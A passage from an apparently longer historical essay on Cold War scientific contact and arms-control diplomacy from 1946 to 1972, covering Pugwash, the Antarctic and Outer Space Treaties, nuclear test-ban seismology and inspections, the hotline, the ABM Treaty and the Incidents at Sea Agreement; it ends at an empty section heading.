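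Taking part came to require much greater sacrifices. Joliot would have given up some priority and perhaps some funding. Bohr asked Roosevelt and Churchill to tell their Soviet ally about a project it already knew about. By 1946 the Americans were discussing giving up their monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet government was being asked to give up the work that could end that monopoly. Verification also became harder. Szilard's laboratories could have noticed if one of them published, but in 1946 no one had a method acceptable to both governments for detecting secret plants.

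Scientists saw the problem first but seldom had the standing to act on it. Joliot's group might have taken the 1939 scheme more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Bohr reached Roosevelt and Churchill, but only as a private person, and they doubted his loyalty. The officials who took over had more authority, although Soviet diplomats had to refer small changes of wording to Stalin. These officials often lacked knowledge of the subject, and Baruch chose as his advisers friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy.

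Official delegates kept meeting through the crises of the early Cold War, including the Berlin blockade of 1948, but they had little left to discuss. Unofficial contact fared worse. Szilard wanted to send Stalin a letter proposing a way out of the deadlock, but could not get permission under the Logan Act, which forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments in a dispute with the United States. He published it as an open letter, and in early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting him.

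## 1953 to 1967: Scientific contact resumes, and Antarctica and outer space are settled by treaty

When Stalin died in March 1953, both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and scientists on the two sides of the Iron Curtain had hardly met for years. The new Soviet leaders relaxed some controls on foreign contact. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, follow the political scientist Matthew Evangelista in treating this thaw as the political precondition for a dialogue between scientists. Bohr had wanted talks before an arms race began, but scientists and diplomats after 1953 had to find out whether rivals could start talking during one.

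### Atoms for Peace and the Geneva conference

In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments give some of their uranium and fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction, to a new international agency. The agency would store it and distribute it for use in electricity, farming and medicine. The first contributions would be small. Eisenhower thought the plan could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of any scheme for worldwide inspection, and he hoped it would open a new channel for discussion with the Soviet Union.

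Eisenhower had other motives too. A panel under Robert Oppenheimer had recently concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union had made too much bomb material for anyone to verify disarmament, because inspectors could never account for all of it. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, writes that the panel wanted the government to tell the public about this danger, and that Eisenhower was reluctant to cause alarm without offering a remedy. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, American officials also expected the Soviet Union to offer reactors to developing countries and did not want it to get the credit. Meanwhile, Eisenhower enlarged the American nuclear stockpile from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 over his presidency.

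The Soviet government agreed to support the agency but promised it very little nuclear material, and the fuel bank remained a token. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with the narrower job of giving technical help and running safeguards, which are inspections and accounts meant to detect whether a country has diverted material from declared civilian plants to weapons.

In 1954 the American government asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to organise an international conference on peaceful atomic energy. Rabi (1956) recalled in *International Cooperation in Science* that colleagues in America and Europe were "even less than lukewarm". They expected a propaganda stunt without Soviet participation, and poor papers because of secrecy. Rabi won over the British, Canadians and French with an attractive list of topics, and in December 1954 the General Assembly approved the conference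 with Soviet support. Scientists from seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then drew up the agenda and banned all political discussion. A UN staff of scientists checked every paper for propaganda.

The conference met in Geneva in August 1955. IAEA's *The Geneva Conference* counts 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers from 38 governments. All the participants were official delegates, but they talked about physics and engineering instead of policy. Soviet scientists surprised the others by releasing detailed fission measurements that both sides had kept secret, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Reveals Its A-Bomb Secrets* reported at the time. French scientists explained how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The American atomic energy commissioner Willard Libby told Time, in *The Atomic Future* (1955), "Now everybody feels he can talk freely."

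Walter Whitman, the conference's secretary-general, wrote in *Assessment of the First Conference* that delegates presented more pure science than engineering, partly because they did not want to give useful know-how to potential competitors. Even so, the two governments had reversed some of their secrecy by letting reactor physics become a normal scientific field again while keeping weapon design secret.

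### What Atoms for Peace gave away

The division was less clear than it looked, because a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium. In September 1955, a month after the Geneva conference, Rabi told a State Department official that without effective controls "even a country like India" would start making nuclear weapons once it had plutonium.

American help contributed to India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974. According to Weiss, the United States sold India ten tonnes of heavy water for a research reactor that Canada supplied. The sale required peaceful use but carried no safeguards, and plutonium from the reactor went into the 1974 explosion. More than a thousand Indian scientists had also taken part in American nuclear energy research since 1955. While governments were drafting the IAEA's statute, Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme and had presided at Geneva, successfully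 argued that countries should keep the plutonium they made.

Critics say Atoms for Peace helped nuclear weapons spread, a charge the Arms Control Association calls "correct but somewhat incomplete". The policy also produced the IAEA, safeguards and the expectation that most countries would do without nuclear weapons. These later helped other governments detect and stop diversion to military use in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

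Miller (2017) offers a broader defence in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, or to obtain them once they had tried. Reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and give a government more to lose from sanctions. Miller's finding answers only part of the charge, because he counted programmes to generate electricity, and the plutonium for India's test came from a research reactor.

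Geneva and Atoms for Peace therefore did most of their damage outside the rivalry they were meant to ease. Americans and Soviets learned fairly little about bombs from each other, since both already had them, but countries without bombs learned much more.

### The manifesto and the first Pugwash conference

Scientists acting privately took up the subject that the Geneva rules excluded. Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, had made nuclear war far more destructive, and fallout from tests frightened people in countries that had no part in the dispute. On 9 July 1955 Bertrand Russell, who had once argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war, read the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to a packed press conference in London. It warned that hydrogen bombs threatened the human race and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Its eleven signatories included Albert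 Einstein, who had signed shortly before his death, and Frédéric Joliot, who had turned down Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939. Only one, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from the Eastern bloc.

Russell planned a conference in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 disrupted it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born American industrialist, then paid for scientists to meet at his house in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The usual count is 22 participants from ten countries:

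- seven from the United States
- three each from the Soviet Union and Japan
- two each from Britain and Canada
- one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland

Kraft and Sachse give the number of Soviet scientists as four. The organisers also left out Eric Burhop, an Australian physicist who attended, because his left-wing politics might have made the meeting look partisan. The participants included Szilard and Weisskopf, who had worked together on the 1939 plan, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who had advised the Soviet delegation on the Baruch Plan.

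They met behind closed doors and spoke for themselves, not for their governments or institutions. Three committees considered the hazards of atomic energy, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. Between sessions they had meals, walks and boat trips. In notes he drafted that August, published as *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash* (1987), Szilard stressed the value of informal talks in which a man could answer with a frown or a smile.

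The Pugwash Conference's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957), which has twenty signatories, observes that when two powers are delicately balanced, "even secondary questions acquire strategic significance", so any solution seems to favour one side. This is close to the claim that talks get harder as more issues are framed as security matters. But the signatories still thought progress was possible. They thought confidence would have to grow from small beginnings, and that even small agreements in limited fields could matter a great deal.

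A five-member Continuing Committee, with Russell as chairman and members from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, turned the meeting into a series. It chose whom to invite, had papers circulated in advance, and imposed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

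### Who was listening

The Soviet government picked its delegates for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. American critics concluded that Pugwash was a propaganda tool. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited the conferences. Eaton added to the suspicion by attacking American foreign policy on television, praising Soviet proposals and accepting the Lenin Peace Prize.

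The organisers defended themselves mainly by avoiding political positions. In 1959 Eaton urged them to endorse a disarmament proposal by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American organiser, refused, saying that statements seeming to support one side would make it impossible to bring all scientists together. The next year the American organisers publicly cut ties with Eaton. Joseph Rotblat, the British physicist who ran the conferences for many years, later acknowledged that a few Soviet participants had come to push the party line, but said most were genuine scientists.

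State selection also made the channel useful. Skobeltsyn and his colleague Alexander Topchiev belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin, while Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders whom their governments distrusted. Evangelista calls this a "paradox of state strength", in which scientists in the more controlled country were less able to criticise their government but could reach it more easily. Western governments began to see the advantage after a conference in Moscow in 1960. People close to power started to attend, such as Jerome Wiesner, soon to be President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the government.

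It is hard to establish how much this contact changed policy, because participants kept few records of sensitive conversations and some government files remain classified. Historians have linked Pugwash to the later talks on nuclear tests and missile defences, but Kraft and Sachse warn that its influence is difficult to trace even there. They also found that delegates never really put aside their national loyalties, especially during crises. It is clearer that regular, confidential contact between scientists was possible twelve years after Hiroshima, provided that the Soviet state permitted it.

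### From the Geophysical Year to the Antarctic Treaty

The small agreement that the Pugwash scientists hoped for came first in Antarctica. The International Geophysical Year (IGY), a coordinated study of the Earth, its oceans and its atmosphere, ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Scientists from both blocs joined, and twelve countries worked in and around Antarctica. The Americans built a station at the South Pole, and the Soviets built another, Vostok, deep in the interior.

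Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* lists seven countries that had already claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no claims but reserved the right to make their own. In 1955, scientists planning the IGY agreed informally that their work would not affect anyone's claim, so that the research could go ahead.

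That understanding would lapse with the IGY, and the Soviet Union intended to keep its stations, some of which were on land that Australia claimed. In May 1958 Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate a treaty. Diplomats held about sixty private meetings in Washington before the formal conference opened in October 1959. The twelve countries signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) on 1 December, and it came into force in June 1961.

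*The Antarctic Treaty* bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although governments may use soldiers and military equipment to support research. At Argentina's urging, it also bans all nuclear explosions. Its second article continues scientific freedom and cooperation "as applied during the International Geophysical Year". No country had to give up a territorial claim or recognise another's, and nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. The twelve governments, and later members that do substantial research there, can send observers to inspect any station at any time.

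In Antarctica, the Soviet government accepted the kind of open inspection that Stalin had refused on Soviet territory. Foreign observers at Vostok would see ice cores and weather instruments but learn nothing about Soviet bomb factories or the location of targets.

### From Sputnik to the Outer Space Treaty

The space age also began with the IGY. In 1955 both superpowers announced that they would launch scientific satellites for it, and on 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first, Sputnik. The rocket was a version of the new Soviet intercontinental missile, and many Americans took the launch as proof that Soviet missiles could reach them, so space was seen as a security issue from the first satellite.

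Western governments had tried to act slightly earlier, proposing in August 1957 to study an inspection system to ensure that objects sent through space were for peaceful purposes only. The Soviet Union, which was then testing its missile and preparing Sputnik, did not accept. From 1958 Soviet diplomats tied limits on military uses of space to other demands, such as the removal of American bases abroad.

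They dropped that linkage in September 1963, soon after the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and in space. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said the Soviet Union was ready to agree not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials had already said they had no plans to do so. On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which welcomed both governments' intentions and called on all countries to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of space. The resolution was not legally binding and did not provide for inspection. The United States supported it because officials thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

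In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The Americans accepted the wider scope. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and came into force that October.

| | Antarctica (1959) | Outer space (1967) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No nuclear explosions or weapons tests | No nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space |
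| Bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests | Banned everywhere south of 60° South, apart from existing rights on the high seas | Banned only on the Moon and other celestial bodies |
| Territory | Existing claims frozen, new ones banned | All claims banned |
| Inspection | Any station at any time | Stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with notice and on a reciprocal basis; nothing in orbit |
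| Left free | Military staff and equipment used for science | Missiles that pass through space, spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit and weapons fired at satellites from the ground |

The Soviet Union soon used one of these gaps. It was developing a missile that would carry a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, announced this in November 1967, a few weeks after the treaty took effect, and said it did not break the ban.

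### Why these agreements were possible

Antarctica had little military value. Space had a great deal, but the treaty left most of its valuable uses unrestricted. Bombs in orbit looked like a poor substitute for missiles on the ground because they would be expensive to maintain, hard to control and out of reach of their targets much of the time. Starting talks early has very little effect on whether something has military value. Waiting helped, because by 1963 both governments knew more about what satellites and missiles could do than they had in 1957. The August 1957 proposal came before anyone had put anything in orbit, but it failed because it might have restricted something the Soviet Union badly wanted.

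Governments accept inspection more readily before they have military secrets to protect. Antarctic stations were few and easy to find, and they held no such secrets. If either superpower had built a missile base there before the treaty, it would have had a strong reason to keep foreigners out. Space is a weaker example, because radar can track a satellite without showing what is inside it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that uncertainty partly because they expected cheating to bring little advantage.

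The International Geophysical Year (IGY) mattered a great deal in Antarctica. It gave the twelve governments stations to protect and a working arrangement on claims that they had to replace by a set date. It mattered less in space, because there it led to a race as well as research. Such programmes take years to prepare, and Soviet scientists could hardly have joined this one under Stalin. The right moment came after a political change in Moscow, and by then Antarctica had been in dispute for decades.

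Whether there is anything to dismantle depends almost entirely on when an agreement is made. In 1946 the Baruch and Gromyko plans each required one side to make a dangerous concession first. In Antarctica and space, both sides only had to continue not doing something. The earlier formula for how much trust a government needs, (*S* − *L*)/(*D* − *L*), shows how much easier this made agreement. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 100 to a government (*D*) and no agreement is worth 60 (*S*). If its rival secretly builds an Antarctic base, the government can discover it and respond, so being cheated might be worth 55 (*L*). The government then needs to be only about 11 per cent confident in the other side, compared with 40 to 80 per cent in most of the invented examples for 1946.

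The rules on territory offer some evidence of the same effect. Countries had already claimed parts of Antarctica before the Antarctic Treaty, so diplomats could only freeze those claims. Nobody had yet claimed the Moon, so they could ban claims altogether. The rules on weapons in space are similar. The 1967 treaty allowed the long-range missiles and spy satellites that both countries already had, and banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither had. But the match is imperfect, because the treaty also allows conventional weapons in orbit, which nobody had either. Governments may also have left orbital bombs unbuilt and agreed to ban them because they did not much want them.

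These cases suggest that it helps to reach agreement before deployment. Governments were treating Antarctica and space as security issues well before the treaties, but the two sides could still agree on things that neither had yet built or greatly valued.

### The five questions

All of these channels opened after nuclear secrecy was entrenched, and Pugwash began when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Participants gave up little, releasing some data at Geneva and risking mainly their reputations at Pugwash. The Antarctic claimants gave up more than the superpowers did, since they had to let rivals work on land they regarded as their own.

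The Geneva and Pugwash meetings produced no commitments that needed verification. Of the two treaties, only the Antarctic Treaty gave its members a thorough way to check compliance, and the United States used it to inspect Soviet stations in 1964. Scientists took the lead at Geneva, Pugwash and the International Geophysical Year, but diplomats negotiated both treaties. The Outer Space Treaty owed more to bargaining between the US and Soviet governments than to any network of experts.

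These channels mostly survived later crises. Pugwash met in Vermont in September 1961, weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall and just after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Rotblat remembered that the tests "cast a deep shadow over the gathering", but Soviet and American scientists continued to meet. Chinese scientists stopped coming after 1960, as China's relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and stayed away for about 25 years. The Antarctic Treaty survived the 1982 war between two of its members, Britain and Argentina, over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty area. Their diplomats kept attending Antarctic meetings together during the war.

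## 1958 to 1972: Test-ban talks, the hotline and limits on missile defence

A ban on nuclear testing required more of the superpowers than the treaties on Antarctica and outer space did, because they would have to stop something they were already doing. By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were exploding bombs in the open air to improve their weapons, and fallout was reaching people far away. In 1954 an American test with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

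The three governments and their allies held two conferences of experts in Geneva in 1958. The Conference of Experts, on detecting nuclear tests, produced an agreed report. The conference on preventing surprise attack ended after nearly six weeks without agreeing on an agenda.

### Two conferences in Geneva

The Conference of Experts began with a misunderstanding about its purpose. When Eisenhower proposed it in April 1958, Khrushchev replied that a test ban was a political question, not a scientific one. Eisenhower then called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible. The American delegates were scientists, with three fairly junior diplomats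 observing, while the Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat.

The scientists could at least work out what instruments, and how many, would detect a nuclear explosion. They soon agreed on methods for the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder to detect because only vibrations in the ground would reveal a well-buried one. The number of listening posts needed depended on the smallest explosion they had to detect. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton (a thousand tonnes of TNT) would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, with a threshold of five kilotons. In August both sides recommended a network based on his plan, which became the Geneva System.

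They left the politicians to settle a dispute over inspections. Inspectors would need to visit the site of any vibration the instruments could not explain, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each visit.

Nobody could define surprise attack so narrowly. That summer, Eisenhower's science adviser James Killian warned the secretary of state in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* that the problem was "wholly different in kind". Aerial inspection could give no more warning than a missile's flight time, about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile. Earlier warning would require watching for preparations such as fuelling, which show that a country is ready to attack but not that it intends to. Killian thought there might be no reliable warning system without agreed limits on weapons.

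The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, refused to discuss such limits. An aide, Minshull (1958), reported in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* that he kept hearing the same reasoning from officers: they had been told that the test-detection talks were purely technical too, and their success had then helped push the United States into halting tests with no inspection system in place. The American delegate, William Foster, therefore went to Geneva with instructions to discuss only methods of inspection.

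The Soviet government, by contrast, told the American embassy in a note that it was useless to consider surprise attack without steps towards disarmament (TASS, *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference*, 1958). Vasily Kuznetsov, the chief Soviet delegate, called for a ban on nuclear weapons and the closure of foreign bases. When the conference adjourned on 18 December, he accused the West of turning it into "a means of preparing a surprise attack", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*.

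Foster thought the meeting had been worth holding. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* records him telling Dulles early in 1959 that he had learned secrecy was a real military asset for the Soviet Union, since hiding missile bases protected them about as well as hardening them against attack. He added that more talks on the same narrow basis would be useless, and that many of the Defense Department officers on his staff now wanted to explore agreements.

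Having a narrow question helped the scientists agree about test detection, partly because it postponed the political dispute. American officers noticed this and made sure that the next technical conference could not make progress.

### How seismologists look for a test

An earthquake or underground explosion sends several kinds of wave through the Earth, of which the P-wave is the fastest. If enough stations record when the P-wave arrives, seismologists can work out where it started. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the P-wave should first move the ground up at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. In 1958, checking this "first motion" was the only method the experts accepted for telling the two apart.

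This method works badly for small events because a weak P-wave often emerges so gradually from the background noise that nobody can see which way it began. Small earthquakes are also much more common than large ones. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to those from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test of September 1957 and the only underground nuclear explosion on which the experts had data. Lowering the threshold of a ban would therefore sharply increase the number of suspicious events and inspections.

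Seismologists also had to convert an event's seismic magnitude, *m*, into an explosive yield. American experts apparently used the formula *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons, so a magnitude of 4.75 meant about 19 kilotons. According to Richards and Zavales, later measurements put the yield at that magnitude at about 10 kilotons in typical Nevada rock and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. From 1960 the negotiators bargained over a limit of 4.75 without knowing that it would have been far stricter for the Soviet Union.

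### New data and the "big hole"

The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the results cast doubt on the Geneva System. Signals from the tests implied that many more earthquakes than expected would resemble an explosion of a given size. The system would reach its 90 per cent standard only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, whereas the experts had estimated 20 to 100.

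Only two of the eight explosions had produced enough data to use. Soviet scientists objected that the Americans had used the wrong model of seismometer, which was a weak argument. Their stronger objection was that the Americans had included readings from a "shadow zone" in their averages. In this zone, between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, a layer deep in the Earth weakens the seismic waves.

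Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research institute RAND, then proposed a way to cheat. If a country set off a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would flex instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, helped Latter present the theory in Geneva late in 1959. Bethe later wrote that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), which met to find ways to strengthen the Geneva System without adding manned posts, thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. It recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten.

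Philip Farley, a State Department official, told Dulles's advisers that the new data did not change the main principle of the experts' report, that inspectors had to check any event the instruments could not identify. More doubtful events therefore meant more inspections. This protected the United States in theory, but it also made a treaty harder to accept for the Soviet government, which relied on secrecy to protect its missiles.

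The pessimism was mistaken. Seismologists learned to compare P-waves with the slower surface waves, which are much stronger in earthquakes than in explosions. By the early 1970s they found that almost no Soviet or Chinese earthquakes each year could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion, whereas Romney had predicted 100 to 500. Richards and Zavales conclude that the Geneva System, which nobody built, would have performed about ten times better than the United States said it needed in 1963.

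In 1958 the experts agreed quickly, but they had data from only one explosion, and opponents of a ban could use each new result to reopen questions the experts had settled. Advocates of early talks seldom mention this drawback.

### The moratorium and the U-2

The day after the Conference of Experts ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once treaty talks began. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and within days all three nuclear powers had stopped testing. Their moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

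In February 1960 the United States proposed banning nuclear tests in the air and under water, as well as underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. It asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and a programme of joint seismic research, provided that all sides also refrained from smaller underground tests for several years. The Americans and British offered a shorter pause. Scientists from the three countries met on 11 May to plan the research, shortly before their leaders were due to meet in Paris.

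By then the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, on 1 May. Khrushchev broke up the Paris summit over the flight, and Soviet scientists withdrew from the research group. The treaty talks continued without much progress. The U-2 incident may have ended a chance of a treaty, but agreement was not assured, because the two sides had not settled the number of inspections.

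President Kennedy tried again in 1961. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, list his concessions, which included letting Soviet scientists examine the American nuclear devices used in seismic research without asking for the same right in return. Tsarapkin answered with a new demand that three administrators, one from each bloc and one from the neutral countries, run the control system together, which would in effect have given Moscow a veto. He also accused France, which had tested its first bomb in February 1960, of doing weapons work for its allies.

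On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had clearly been preparing for some time. Kennedy had not ordered preparations for a major American series, because he expected news of them to leak and look like a decision to test. An uninspected moratorium therefore suited the more secretive government better. A panel led by Bethe studied the Soviet tests and concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

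### Seven inspections or three

The number of inspections became the main obstacle to a complete ban.

| Date | Yearly inspections the West wanted in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No figure; the number should be a political decision |
| Spring 1961 | 20, then 12 to 20 depending on the number of seismic events | Three |
| August 1962 | No figure, but fewer than before | None |
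| December 1962 | Eight to ten | Two or three |
| Early 1963 | Seven | Three, withdrawn in April |

A simple calculation shows how much the last gap, between three inspections and seven, mattered. In 1962 American research suggested that 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were twelve events, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 25 per cent chance of reaching the test with three inspections and a 58 per cent chance with seven. But a country developing a new weapon would probably need several tests. If four of the twelve events were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 75 per cent with three inspections and about 99 per cent with seven.

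These figures overstate the inspectors' chances, because they assume that a visit to the right place would produce proof. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1958, noted that a team might have to search forty to eighty square miles. Even so, three inspections would have been a serious deterrent to a series of tests, though not to a single test.

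The two governments also misunderstood each other about the number of inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three a year, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Kuznetsov that two to four would be enough. Dean remembered saying eight to ten. Kennedy (1963), in a reply dated 28 December and published the following month, welcomed Khrushchev's acceptance of inspection in principle but kept to Dean's figure, and the Americans treated the offer as a starting point for bargaining. The concession had hurt Khrushchev politically at home. He later complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between the two leaders, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections on the understanding that this would settle the matter.

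They may also have meant different things by an inspection. According to the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum in which Khrushchev would allow at most two or three "invitational" inspections. Requiring an invitation would presumably have let the Soviet government refuse an inspection, a power the Americans had opposed since 1958.

At the 1962 Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes, to reduce the need for foreigners on Soviet soil. Western experts had worried that Soviet staff could reverse a station's readings by switching a few wires, while Soviet officials feared that foreign staff would spy. A sealed box could ease both worries. Within weeks the Soviet government had taken up the idea in the official talks, which makes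 this one of the clearest cases of an unofficial proposal entering government bargaining. But Soviet diplomats wanted the boxes to replace inspections, while the Americans wanted both. When private talks ended in January 1963, the Americans thought they might manage with seven boxes, but the Soviets would accept only three.

### What the Cuban missile crisis changed

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Their leaders had to bargain through slow, improvised channels. American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and he broadcast his final acceptance over Moscow radio to save time.

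On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders are less likely to misread a written text than a hurried spoken translation. Each side wrote in its own language. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. People had suggested such a line before the crisis, but the governments did not build one until the crisis prompted them to.

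The test ban moved just as quickly. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, for the first time without also asking for a moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and gave up on a complete ban within days, because they could not agree how to check for underground tests. Ministers from the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It contains no inspection system, because each government could monitor the three environments it covers with its own instruments from outside the other's territory.

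The terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty were almost identical to a draft that the West had offered in August 1962 and the Soviet Union had rejected. Eisenhower had proposed a narrower version in 1959. The Cuban missile crisis made both leaders keener to agree, but they already had a text to use, and five years of talks had shown them which tests they could detect from abroad.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised extensive underground testing. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales think that the supposed weakness of seismology did much to prevent a complete ban. But they also report that a complete ban probably lacked the votes to pass the US Senate in 1963, even if the two sides had agreed on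 how many inspections to allow, so better seismology might not have been enough.

### How the case against missile defence travelled

By the early 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down incoming warheads. A group of American scientists and strategists came to think that such defences would make both countries less safe, although most people thought it obvious that a country should defend its cities if it could.

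Suppose a country deters attack by making sure that 100 of its warheads would reach the other side. If its rival builds a defence that might stop half of them, the country will want 200. If the defence then works badly in a war, as an untried system easily might, all 200 could arrive. A partial defence also works best against the few missiles that survive a first strike, so in a crisis its owner has a reason to attack first, and its rival has a reason to fear that attack. As long as an extra warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the attacker can always offset the defence by adding warheads.

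The American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this case at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The Soviet participants were unconvinced. Later that year Nikolai Talensky, a retired Soviet general who attended Pugwash meetings, published an article defending ABMs as purely protective. But the same people kept meeting at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty. Some of the Soviet scientists began to change their minds.

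The Soviet government took longer to accept the argument for limiting missile defence. In June 1967 Defence Secretary McNamara put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. A month later the Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of the American proposal to limit anti-ballistic missiles. In 1968 the Soviet government agreed to talks on both offensive and defensive missiles. The Americans postponed the talks when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and they opened in November 1969.

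President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each government would use its own satellites and other instruments to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's instruments. A joint commission would discuss any doubts about compliance. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

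### A channel between navies

American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, crossing one another's paths and aiming guns in mock attacks. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement the day before the ABM Treaty was signed. The agreement forbade simulated attacks and required ships to signal their intentions. Each navy would report incidents directly to the other through its naval attaché, and officers from both would meet every year to review the complaints.

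The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or what it carried. It needed no inspectors, because a ship's crew can see when another ship breaks the rules. Both navies wanted to avoid losing sailors by accident, and officers who knew the work ran the channel with little publicity. The two navies were deeply hostile when they set it up. The agreement therefore counts against the idea that rivals must start talking before security thinking hardens.

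### Did the experts make the difference?

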